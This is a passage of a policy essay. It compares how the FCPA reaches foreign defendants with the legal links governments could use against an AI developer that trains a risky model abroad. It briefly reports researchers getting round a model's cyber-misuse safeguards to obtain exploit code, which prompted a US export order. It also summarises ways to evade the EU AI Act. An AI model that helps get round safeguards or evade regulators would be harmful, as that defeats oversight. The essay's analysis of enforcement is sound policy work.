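Plenty of evidence showed that Hoskins did what the Americans asked. Frederic Pierucci, who ran boiler sales from the American subsidiary, told him to issue the revised agreements, and Hoskins asked for Pierucci's "all clear" before offering one consultant better payment terms. But Pierucci had not hired him, could not fire him and had no say in his pay, and Hoskins could not sign contracts for the subsidiary. The majority concluded that Hoskins had supported the American company because that was his department's job, and that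 this did not put him under the company's control.

Judge Raymond Lohier, dissenting, thought the majority had given too much weight to the organisation chart. A witness had testified that Pierucci "called the shots" on Tarahan, and Lohier considered it enough that the subsidiary controlled Hoskins's part in that project. He admitted that the evidence of the subsidiary's power to end Hoskins's involvement was "slim", but thought the jury was entitled to rely on it. He also warned that the ruling would give American companies a reason to avoid formal control over foreign colleagues who arrange bribes.

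Lohier's warning is plausible, though the case contains no evidence that any company reorganised for this purpose. Many would not need to, because multinationals often resemble Alstom, according to the law firm Steptoe, with support staff in one foreign subsidiary serving business units everywhere. The ruling therefore protects a fairly common kind of employee.

### The Fifth Circuit's answer

The other main appeal ruling concerns two Swiss-based wealth managers, Daisy Rafoi-Bleuler and Paulo Murta. Prosecutors in Texas accused them of setting up bank accounts that US-based businesses used to pay officials of Venezuela's state energy company. Rafoi-Bleuler, a Swiss citizen, never entered the United States during the alleged scheme. Murta, a citizen of Portugal and Switzerland, allegedly attended one meeting in Miami.

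The trial judge dismissed all the charges. He held that the court had no jurisdiction without an agency relationship in the United States, and that "agent" was unconstitutionally vague when prosecutors used it to reach a foreigner. In February 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed him on both points. Judge Engelhardt (2023) wrote in *United States of America v. Daisy Teresa Rafoi Bleuler* that whether the FCPA reaches conduct abroad is part of the case prosecutors must prove and does not affect the court's power to hear it. The indictment alleged that both defendants were agents of a domestic concern, which was enough to go to trial.

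The court also accepted the Miami meeting as a basis for charging Murta under the territorial class. He objected that prosecuting him over a single visit was unfair. Engelhardt answered that the Constitution requires a sufficient connection with the United States, and that sending bribe money unlawfully from or through the country harms American interests. Murta also had fair warning, which required only that he could understand that his conduct was criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere, not necessarily in the United States.

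Prosecutors won the Texas appeal and lost the Connecticut one, but the two courts disagree less than those results suggest. Both gave "agent" its ordinary legal meaning, which requires control. In the Connecticut case, the Second Circuit was reviewing the evidence after a full trial. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit was deciding only whether the charges were properly made, and prosecutors might still have failed to prove that anyone in the United States controlled Rafoi-Bleuler.

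The Fifth Circuit expressly left open whether prosecutors can charge someone outside the listed classes with conspiracy. In 2019 a federal judge in Illinois had ruled that they can, in the case of Dmytro Firtash, a Ukrainian businessman accused of arranging bribes in India for licences to mine titanium. Firtash had not been in the United States, but one alleged conspirator was a US permanent resident and so a domestic concern. For now, whether a foreigner can be charged with conspiracy depends partly on where in the United States prosecutors bring the case.

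The DOJ and SEC read the 2018 Hoskins ruling narrowly, as a limit on charging individuals in the Second Circuit. They still maintain that a foreign company without a US listing can be guilty of conspiring with an American company.

### Following the money

Hoskins won twice on the FCPA, but his money-laundering convictions stood, and the trial judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison for them.

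The US money-laundering law makes it a crime to send money out of the country to promote certain other crimes, including FCPA violations. Unlike the FCPA, it isn't limited to certain categories of defendants. It applies to a foreigner abroad if the conduct takes place partly in the United States and the transactions exceed $10,000. The American subsidiary was a domestic concern, so its bribes violated the FCPA no matter who helped arrange them. Hoskins could therefore be guilty of helping to move money for a crime that he could not commit himself.

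The payments went from Connecticut to Sharafi in Maryland and then to Indonesia. Hoskins argued that these could be separate transactions, in which case Connecticut was the wrong place to try him for the transfers abroad. The Second Circuit approved a jury instruction allowing them to be treated as one transaction if each was an integral part of a single plan. The Fifth Circuit later held that a foreigner can commit this offence without being physically present in the United States, citing similar rulings from two other appeals courts.

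Prosecutors can charge foreign officials who take bribes with laundering the proceeds, as Jenner & Block's *Hoskins II Foreign National Liability* explains. The FCPA itself does not punish these officials, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit refused to let prosecutors charge them with conspiring to violate it. Prosecutors also use the mail and wire fraud laws and the Travel Act, which covers the use of interstate or foreign travel and communications for certain crimes.

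For this reason, Arnold & Porter's *Agent Zero* (2022) predicts that Hoskins will have only a modest effect on the prosecution of individuals for foreign bribery. That seems right when the money starts in an American account, but the substitute is much weaker if the bribe moves in euros between European banks, or if the defendant gave advice and had no part in the payments.

### One engineer, several outcomes

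Imagine a German engineer, Lena, who works in Munich for a German company listed only in Frankfurt. The company's Texas subsidiary is bidding to build a desalination plant abroad. Lena recommends a consultant, knowing he will bribe the host country's water minister, and emails her approval to the subsidiary in Texas. The subsidiary then wires him $1 million from its American bank to his account in Dubai.

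The subsidiary is liable as a domestic concern. Lena's liability depends on which link prosecutors can prove, and small differences in the facts can greatly affect it.

| Link or changed fact | Does US law reach Lena? |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy with the subsidiary | Not in the Second Circuit. The Fifth Circuit has left the question open, and a judge in Illinois has allowed such a charge. |
| Agent of the subsidiary | Only if it controlled her work. Following its requests was not enough in Hoskins. |
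| She flies to Houston to plan the bribe | Yes, because she acts on US territory. |
| The German parent lists its shares in New York | Probably, as an issuer's employee. The email or the wire supplies the link to interstate commerce, but she could contest personal jurisdiction. |
| She is a US citizen | Yes, even if the scheme never touches the United States. |
| Money laundering, based on the wire from Texas | Probably, if prosecutors can prove that she knowingly helped to arrange it. |
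| The parent pays instead, in dollars that only clear in New York | Uncertain. JGC settled a case with this kind of link, but courts have rarely tested it. |
| The parent pays instead, in euros between European banks | Not through the payment. Prosecutors would need one of the other links. |

Lena does the same wrong in most of these rows, and only her passport, her travel, her employer's stock listing or the currency of the payment changes. A careful conspirator could avoid several of these links to the United States by staying at home and paying in euros, but few people who run a business with an American subsidiary could avoid them all. Even with a sound charge, prosecutors can't bring her to trial until some country arrests her or agrees to extradite her.

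### Is this legal imperialism?

De la Torre asks whether American enforcement amounts to legal imperialism, because the United States applies its own idea of corruption to foreigners whose conduct has little connection to the country. He wants courts to weigh other countries' interests and to be less willing to apply the FCPA as that connection weakens. Enforcement also invites suspicion because the $218 million JGC paid over bribes in Nigeria went to the US government.

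The usual reply is that the people on the list chose their contact with the United States. A company that lists its shares in New York to raise American capital can be expected to accept American rules in return. Someone who works for an American company or flies to Miami to plan a bribe has made a similar choice. Lynch thought the reply applied even to Hoskins, who was not on the list, because he had allegedly reached into the United States to help an American company break American law. Lynch wrote that prosecuting him was not an attempt to "rule the world". Britain and France had both joined the Convention and promised to punish the same conduct.

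The Convention largely answers the complaint about an American definition of corruption, at least among its parties. It also supports a broad view of territorial jurisdiction, since its official commentary says jurisdiction should not require an extensive physical connection to the bribe. When the OECD's examiners reviewed the United States in 2020, they worried that American jurisdiction was too narrow. They wrote that it would violate the Convention if American courts treated people who conspire to bribe foreign officials more leniently than those who conspire to bribe domestic ones.

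But the argument that defendants chose their ties to the United States does not cover every link that prosecutors have used. A company that sells oil equipment may have to accept dollars because its customers pay in them, and the sender of an email rarely knows its route. Courts have also examined these links least. The case for American jurisdiction is much stronger when a defendant listed shares in New York, worked under an American company's control or attended a meeting in the United States.

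## The links that could reach an AI developer abroad

The FCPA reaches foreigners through links such as a stock listing in New York, an American employer or a meeting in Miami. Some of these links exist for AI developers too. A frontier developer also needs chips, data centres and a great deal of money, and a few states control much of the supply.

To compare the links, imagine a company called Norland that has moved to a permissive state and is about to train a model that its former home country forbids. Each link gives some government a hold over Norland, its staff or its suppliers.

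### Passports

A state may regulate its own citizens wherever they are. The United States already uses this power in the chip industry. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved. ASML, a Dutch supplier of chip-making machines, responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

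A similar rule could forbid Americans from working on Norland's model. Existing rules against helping foreign weapons programmes and some military intelligence agencies might cover a little of that work, but there is no general American ban on training dangerous models abroad.

Such a ban would give prosecutors leverage over individuals, but Norland could replace them with staff of other nationalities. An American engineer could also renounce citizenship, though few people with family at home would do that for a job. The threat of prosecution works best on people who intend to return home.

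### Shares and investors

Alphabet, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba all trade on US exchanges. Besides enforcing the accounting rules, the SEC can punish listed companies for false statements that matter to investors, which could include statements about safety. The SEC cannot stop a training run, and a company can avoid most of these duties by staying private.

The threat of losing a listing can still influence governments. In 2020 Congress ordered the SEC to ban trading in foreign companies if American inspectors could not examine their auditors. China had refused such inspections for years but allowed them in 2022, when its largest technology companies were at risk of the ban.

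Investors are a separate link. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological. The Treasury could in principle extend such a rule to other countries. The rule would apply only to American investors, so Norland could still take money from, say, a sovereign wealth fund in the Gulf.

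### Selling into Europe

The EU's main link is its market. Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work, and providers and users elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU.

If Norland offers its chatbot in Lyon, it has to comply as a provider, whether it sells subscriptions or gives the chatbot away. If a company in Singapore uses Norland's system to score loan applicants for a bank in Madrid, the rule on outputs applies. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must usually also appoint a representative in the EU, so that regulators have someone to contact.

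Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

None of this applies to a model that Norland trains abroad and never offers in Europe. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Norland would have no duties under the Act if it used its model in-house to design a more powerful successor, or guarded the files so badly that a criminal group stole them, even though Europeans would be exposed to the consequences.

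Companies that do want European business may try to stay technically outside the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes several ways to follow the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. A company could run its model outside the EU and pass the output to an employee who is also outside the EU, whose decision then affects people in Europe. It could argue that Europe received a human decision and no AI output. A company could also use ordinary software in place of the employee, for example to merge an AI system's labels for a video into a single search tag before sending it to Europe.

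The AI Act's drafters anticipated some of this. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act, extends it to output intended for use in the EU. Courts may also be unsympathetic to companies that try to avoid a law this way. When Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers, a judge refused to dismiss the case, since the photographs came from Illinois residents and an Illinois internet address. The paper also has few examples of companies avoiding the AI Act, which was still new in 2025.

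These tricks would be of little use to a company selling a chatbot to millions of Europeans, because employees cannot act as intermediaries for every answer. The research exemption is a more serious loophole for a frontier developer. It covers models developed solely for scientific research and does not clearly exclude commercial laboratories. A company could do its riskiest work under the exemption and later use the results in a product.

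### The power to rule and the power to collect

Even when a law clearly covers a foreign company, a regulator may have no way to make the company pay. Clearview AI, an American company, gathered billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. The EU's data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Under that law, the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The French regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

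Clearview replied to the Dutch regulator that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. The decision would be hard to enforce in practice, because Clearview has no European bank account or office to seize. Regulators would need help from American courts, which generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that European authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines.

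The British case shows how long even the first step can take. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling, held that British data protection law did cover Clearview, and sent the rest of the company's appeal back to the lower tribunal. More than three years after issuing the fine, the regulator had established its power to rule on Clearview's conduct but had not collected any money.

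Courts in the United States, where Clearview is based, had more success. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave people in the company's database a 23 per cent stake in it.

The Dutch regulator has since said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Charges there could make a manager wary of visiting Europe, which is some deterrent, but they would not delete the photographs Clearview holds.

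A developer with large European sales is much more exposed to EU enforcement than Clearview, because the EU can cut off its revenue there. If Norland has no business in Europe, the EU could do little to enforce a fine against it.

### American clouds in other countries

Norland may not own the computers it trains on. Many developers rent theirs from cloud companies, the largest of which are American. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia has authority over the building and the United States over the company.

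Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far this second kind of authority extends. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about computing projects in each of 193 countries, then worked from the news reports, government announcements and industry sources it found. Their data, collected through the third quarter of 2024, cover 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total.

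For each project, the researchers looked for the operator, meaning the company that ran the data centre or provided its cloud services. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power, which companies rarely publish.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
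| Local, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but those were the larger ones. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. If American companies run 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the United States has a link to 54 + (0.48 × 46), or about 76 per cent of the total.

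The 76 per cent figure is very rough, as the researchers stress. The 54 per cent figure comes from a market survey of the giant data centres run by the biggest technology companies, so it may not hold for computing in general. Chinese projects are probably undercounted, which would make the American share look too big. But some of the projects with no known operator may be American, and where the operator is known, US companies account for about 75 per cent of the investment. The data also predates two years of very heavy building.

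A link to a data centre also doesn't in itself give control over what happens inside it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes measures governments could ask cloud companies to take, such as checking who their customers are, as banks do, keeping records of heavy use, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off those who break the rules. From billing and basic hardware data, a cloud company can probably tell that a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. Without access to the customer's code, it can't see which data went into the model or whether the customer ran a required safety test.

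So the cloud link suits a ban on training above a compute threshold. It would do much less to enforce a duty to test.

Very little of this is law. A 2023 executive order by President Biden started to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The CLOUD Act allows warrants for stored data, a much smaller demand than an order to shut off a paying customer in another country.

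Norland could escape by building its own data centre or renting from a local operator. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will move to places with laxer rules unless many countries adopt the same duties.

### Chips

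Norland would still need chips. In Richardson and colleagues' data, every AI project for which they could identify the chips used American designs.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips. Its rules extend to chips made abroad with American technology, so they cover many chips made in Taiwan and can apply when a company in one foreign country ships them to another. Control over chip-making equipment is more widely shared. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls.

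For years these rules did not cover rented computing power. The Bureau took the view in 2009 that renting it out was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they could not buy.

A new rule partly closed this gap on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies according to where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. The threshold is 12 million units of "total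 processing performance". An Nvidia H200 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 chips reach the threshold, a tiny number by the standards of frontier training.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would therefore lose the exemption and need a licence for its next shipment of chips there.

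The Bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, tighter limits on chip sales or a lower status in the export control system. No other American measure on AI comes as close to penalising a state for being permissive. But the rule's purpose is to keep computing power from rivals, so a company from a friendly country can still buy the chips and train recklessly. Commerce would have to attach safety conditions to its licences to turn the rule into a safety measure.

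Chips are the hardest thing on the list for Norland to replace, but control over them has limits. Refusing a licence doesn't affect chips that have already arrived, and Richardson and colleagues expect foreign buyers to find substitutes over time. American policy also keeps changing, so a developer might reasonably hope to wait out any version it dislikes. The Trump administration announced the end of Biden's worldwide chip rule in May 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began deciding case by case whether to allow exports of chips such as the H200 to China, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Ten months later it tightened the rules on renting.

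### Banks

Prosecutors in bribery cases have used dollar payments that cleared in New York as a jurisdictional link. Sanctions work more directly through banks. If the Treasury put Norland on its sanctions list, Americans could not deal with it, and foreign banks would probably stop serving it to protect their access to dollars. Norland would then struggle to pay for chips, cloud services or foreign staff.

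The US president can impose sanctions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. No sanctions programme specifically covers dangerous AI development, and the law behind most sanctions forbids the president to block trade in "informational materials", a term that might cover some AI models and their outputs. Sanctions also hurt a company's ordinary employees as well as its directors, and a developer backed by a government can be paid in another currency. Each use of sanctions gives other countries another reason to build payment systems that bypass banks in New York.

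### The model itself: June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took the new step of treating an AI model as an export. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which could use it to find weaknesses in their own software.

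Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff, from using two of its models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

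The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the flaw could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the software weaknesses minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including older and much smaller ones, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they included rivals' models that outsiders can check.

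On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company had not gone to court. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship, which may let it obey a future order without cutting off Americans.

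### Was it legal?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had sent many such letters about chip sales to China. But none had been nearly so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and lawyers found several problems with it. One of the regulations it cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. The larger question was whether anyone had exported anything, since users send prompts and receive answers while the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

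American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers ordinary use of a model, because the user never sees its files or code. The Commerce Department might answer that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet showing the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

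Rozenshtein is somewhat more favourable to the government and calls its authority plausible. The model's files are clearly technology, and a particular answer might be too, if it contained what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. But he doubts that remote use of a model is in itself an export. The House of Representatives seems to have shared that doubt, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule on data centres doesn't settle the question, because it requires licences for chips but doesn't cover the use of a model.

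Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had been building Fable into its product, and its developers in Canada had lost access. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the export control laws. It asked the judge to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, which ended most of what Legion wanted the judge to stop.

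### What an export order can reach

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port where inspectors can count crates. The June order fits that view poorly, because Anthropic itself was the chokepoint and within hours switched off a product used around the world. None of the bribery cases moved nearly that fast.

But the order worked because Anthropic and its management were in the United States. If Norland trained its model abroad, Commerce would have nobody to send the letter to. This link is therefore most useful before a company moves. Norland would want to take its existing model files with it, and sending those abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a prompt is. No general licence requirement covers such files now, because the Trump administration dropped Biden's chip rule, which contained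 the only one. Commerce could still send another "is informed" letter, on firmer legal ground than in June. Norland would then lose its head start, though its engineers could train a new model if they had enough chips.

### Ranking the links

The table ranks the links by their strength against Norland once it has moved. Chips come first because Norland cannot train without them, whether or not it wants foreign customers. The European market comes second because the law already exists, while the cloud link depends mostly on duties that nobody has yet imposed. The order is a judgement, and new statutes could change it. For example, a law requiring American cloud companies to refuse unlicensed training runs would probably move the cloud above the European market.

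| Link | Who holds it | Strength against Norland | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips and chip-making equipment | United States, with the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan | High for new chips, low for those already installed | Medium. Substitutes will improve, and US policy changes often |
| 2. Sales into the market | EU | High if Norland needs European customers, almost none if it keeps the model in-house | High |
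| 3. US-run cloud services | United States | Medium. Wide reach, but few legal duties today | Medium. Local operators can replace American ones |
| 4. Banks | Mainly the United States | Medium. Severe once sanctions are in place, but no AI programme exists | Medium. Each use encourages alternatives |
| 5. Stock listing and investors | United States | Low. Norland can stay private and raise money elsewhere | Low |
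| 6. Nationality of founders and staff | Each state, over its own citizens | Low without a new law, and then only against individuals | High for each person, low for the company |
| 7. The model as an export | United States | Very high before the move, low after it | Low. The legal basis is disputed |

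## Detecting violations and punishing them in time

A government that controls Norland's access to chips or European customers can act only once it knows what Norland is doing. Bribery is similarly hard to detect because the briber and the official both want secrecy, and there is rarely an obvious victim to complain.

### How bribes come to light

The most common known source of foreign bribery cases is the company itself. The OECD, in *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017), examined 263 schemes that had ended in sanctions since 1999 and found that companies had reported 59 of them, or 22 per cent. Requests for legal assistance between countries accounted for 7 per cent, whistleblowers and the press for 2 per cent each, and tax authorities and embassies for about 1 per cent each. The source was unknown for 55 per cent of the schemes, so companies reported about half of those with a known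 source.

Whistleblowers matter more than their 2 per cent share suggests, because many of them complain to their employer first. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) looked at how self-reporting companies had learned of their own bribes. Internal audits uncovered 31 per cent of these cases, checks before a merger or acquisition 28 per cent, and whistleblowers 17 per cent. The press also has an indirect effect. According to the OECD's *The role of media and investigative journalism in combating corruption*, a reporter's questions can prompt a company to investigate itself or a bank to report a suspicious payment.

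Outside auditors sometimes alert authorities too. In Switzerland, Addax Petroleum's auditor prompted an investigation by publicly withdrawing. Rivals that lose a contract have a motive to complain but seldom have the documents to prove a bribe. The OECD's figures do not count rivals separately.

Self-reports are also the most likely to end in punishment. In a sample of 65 cases from five countries, all nine self-reports led to sanctions, compared with 25 per cent of cases that began with the media and 20 per cent that began with whistleblowers, according to the OECD's *Trust and corporate liability* (2019). A company usually reports itself after its lawyers have found proof, when it is already inclined to settle, so the lower rate for whistleblower cases does not mean that whistleblowers are unreliable.

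Self-reporting works best when one part of a company discovers another part's violation. When one company acquires another, for example, the buyer's accountants have no reason to protect the previous managers. But at a frontier AI developer, the chief executive might personally decide to skip a safety test, and nobody with the authority to report it would want to.

### What a company gets for confessing

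In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first department-wide self-disclosure policy, which covers all corporate crime except certain antitrust cases. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly repairs the damage, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company may still have to give up its profits from the crime, as the insurer Liberty Mutual did in 2025 under an earlier version of the policy.

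Some companies narrowly miss these conditions. They may have reported in good faith but not in a way that qualifies as voluntary, or the crime may have been unusually serious. Unless the circumstances are especially bad, such a company gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the sentencing range. In all other cases, prosecutors decide what to offer.

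The policy also puts pressure on companies that receive an employee's complaint. To keep its chance of avoiding charges, the company must report to the government as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 120 days at most. Managers who delay risk losing this leniency if the employee goes to the government.

This bargain would fit badly with current AI laws. Under 2016 Justice Department guidance quoted by the OECD, a disclosure that the law already requires does not count as voluntary. Reports made only to a state government generally don't qualify under the 2026 policy either. A developer that reported a safety incident to California, as SB 53 requires, would therefore get no credit toward a federal declination. Legislators who want both compulsory reports and a reward for candour would need a separate penalty discount, perhaps for developers that report early and disclose more than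 the law requires.

### TIGO Guatemala: ten years from report to settlement

Millicom, a telecommunications group based in Luxembourg, owned 55 per cent of the mobile operator TIGO Guatemala. A local partner owned the rest and had operational control. From 2012 to 2018, TIGO made monthly payments to members of Guatemala's Congress in return for favourable laws. One law let the company replace a 15-year contract for radio frequencies with a 20-year one. Another required operators to block phone signals around prisons and set technical specifications that initially only TIGO could meet.

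Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) reports that a courier flew duffel bags of cash to TIGO's helipad until 2013, when an emergency landing at a military base prompted an investigation. Later funds came from an inflated $12 million contract and from a drug trafficker's laundered cash.

In 2015, Millicom told the Justice Department about improper payments. But the partner blocked Millicom's access to information and kept it from making TIGO's staff cooperate. By the time the department closed the case in April 2018, the monthly payments had continued for almost three years after Millicom's report. Some of the criminal conduct went on after the case closed.

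In 2020 prosecutors obtained new evidence from other sources and reopened the investigation. Millicom bought out its partner the next year for about $2.2 billion. With full control, it could dismiss the people involved and open the company's files. TIGO settled in November 2025 through a two-year deferred prosecution agreement, paying a $60 million fine and $58.2 million in forfeiture.

The fine was half the minimum of the sentencing range, so that minimum must have been about $120 million. The Department of Justice says in *TIGO Guatemala Paid Over $118M To Resolve Foreign Bribery Investigation* that it gave significant weight to the 2015 report. TIGO did not qualify for a declination because the bribery had continued and involved drug money.

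Millicom did what the policy asks for, but the bribes continued because it could not control its subsidiary. An American developer could have the same trouble if it owned most of a foreign laboratory but a local partner ran the data centre. Prosecutors would then need another way to stop the work, such as cutting off the laboratory's supply of chips.

### When does bribery pay?

A company that cares only about money will break the law if it expects to profit. To deter it, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain:

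*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the full cost to the company if the authorities catch it, and *G* the gain after paying the bribe. If *G* is $10 million and the authorities catch one briber in ten, *F* has to exceed $100 million to deter bribery.

Penalties in 41 per cent of cases in the OECD's 2014 report equalled 100 to 200 per cent of the proceeds, and the preface cited this as one reason the business case against corruption was clear. But even a penalty of twice the gain deters a company only if it expects to be caught more than half the time.

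Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, estimated the share of bribe-paying companies under the FCPA that the authorities caught. They used the 143 bribery cases that US authorities had brought against listed companies by May 2013 to identify traits that went with bribery, such as large size, many foreign markets and sales in corrupt countries. They then searched for the same traits among 6,857 listed companies with foreign sales. Their model classed 1,567 as bribers at some point between 1975 and 2010, and the authorities had caught 100 of those, or 6.4 per cent.

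The average bribery project then looks like this, with every amount given as a share of the company's stock market value.

| | Share of market value |
|---|---|
| Value of the project | 3.25% |
| Bribe | −0.58% |
| Expected cost of detection (6.4% × 5.06%) | −0.32% |
| Expected profit | 2.35% |

The 5.06 per cent includes fines, legal bills, the fall in share price when a company corrects false accounts, and damage to its reputation. To reduce the expected profit to zero, the authorities would have to catch 52.8 per cent of bribers or make being caught 8.3 times as costly. They control only the fines and the cost of monitoring, so those would have to rise about 22-fold.

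Companies charged only with bribery made a small net gain on average, even after being caught. Thirteen others were also charged with financial fraud, and their projects ended in losses averaging about 30 per cent of market value, much of it from lost reputation. Investors and business partners seem to mind false accounts far more than bribes, which gives some support to making lies about safety the central AI offence. A developer with no listed shares would face less of this pressure, though its customers and lenders might still react.

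The 6.4 per cent detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation. The model that produced it assumes that undetected bribers resemble those the authorities caught, and some of the companies it flagged may be innocent, which would make the true rate higher. When Karpoff and colleagues tested the model on 45 later cases, it flagged 43 of them. This shows that the model can identify the kind of company prosecutors charge, but not that the uncharged companies it flagged were guilty. The conclusion would hold even if the detection rate were 20 per cent, because the average project would still have an expected profit of about 1.7 per cent of market value.

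The calculation also leaves out the risk to managers themselves, who may fear prison more than the company fears a fine. In the cases studied, 31 people went to prison, for an average of 15.3 months.

### Fines in AI law

New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue, and the percentage falls as revenue rises. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation.

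The EU can fine a large developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could gain $50 million by skipping a month of required safety tests. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would deter the developer if it thought its chance of being caught was above 8.3 per cent. If that chance were 6.4 per cent, as Karpoff and colleagues estimated for bribery, the expected fine would be about $38 million, less than the developer would gain by skipping the tests.

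Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, though New York and California can fine a developer separately for each violation. Violations may also be easier to detect than bribery, because there are few frontier developers and their releases are public. But if a company secretly uses an untested model to build its successor, that is harder to detect, more like bribery, because the evidence stays inside the company.

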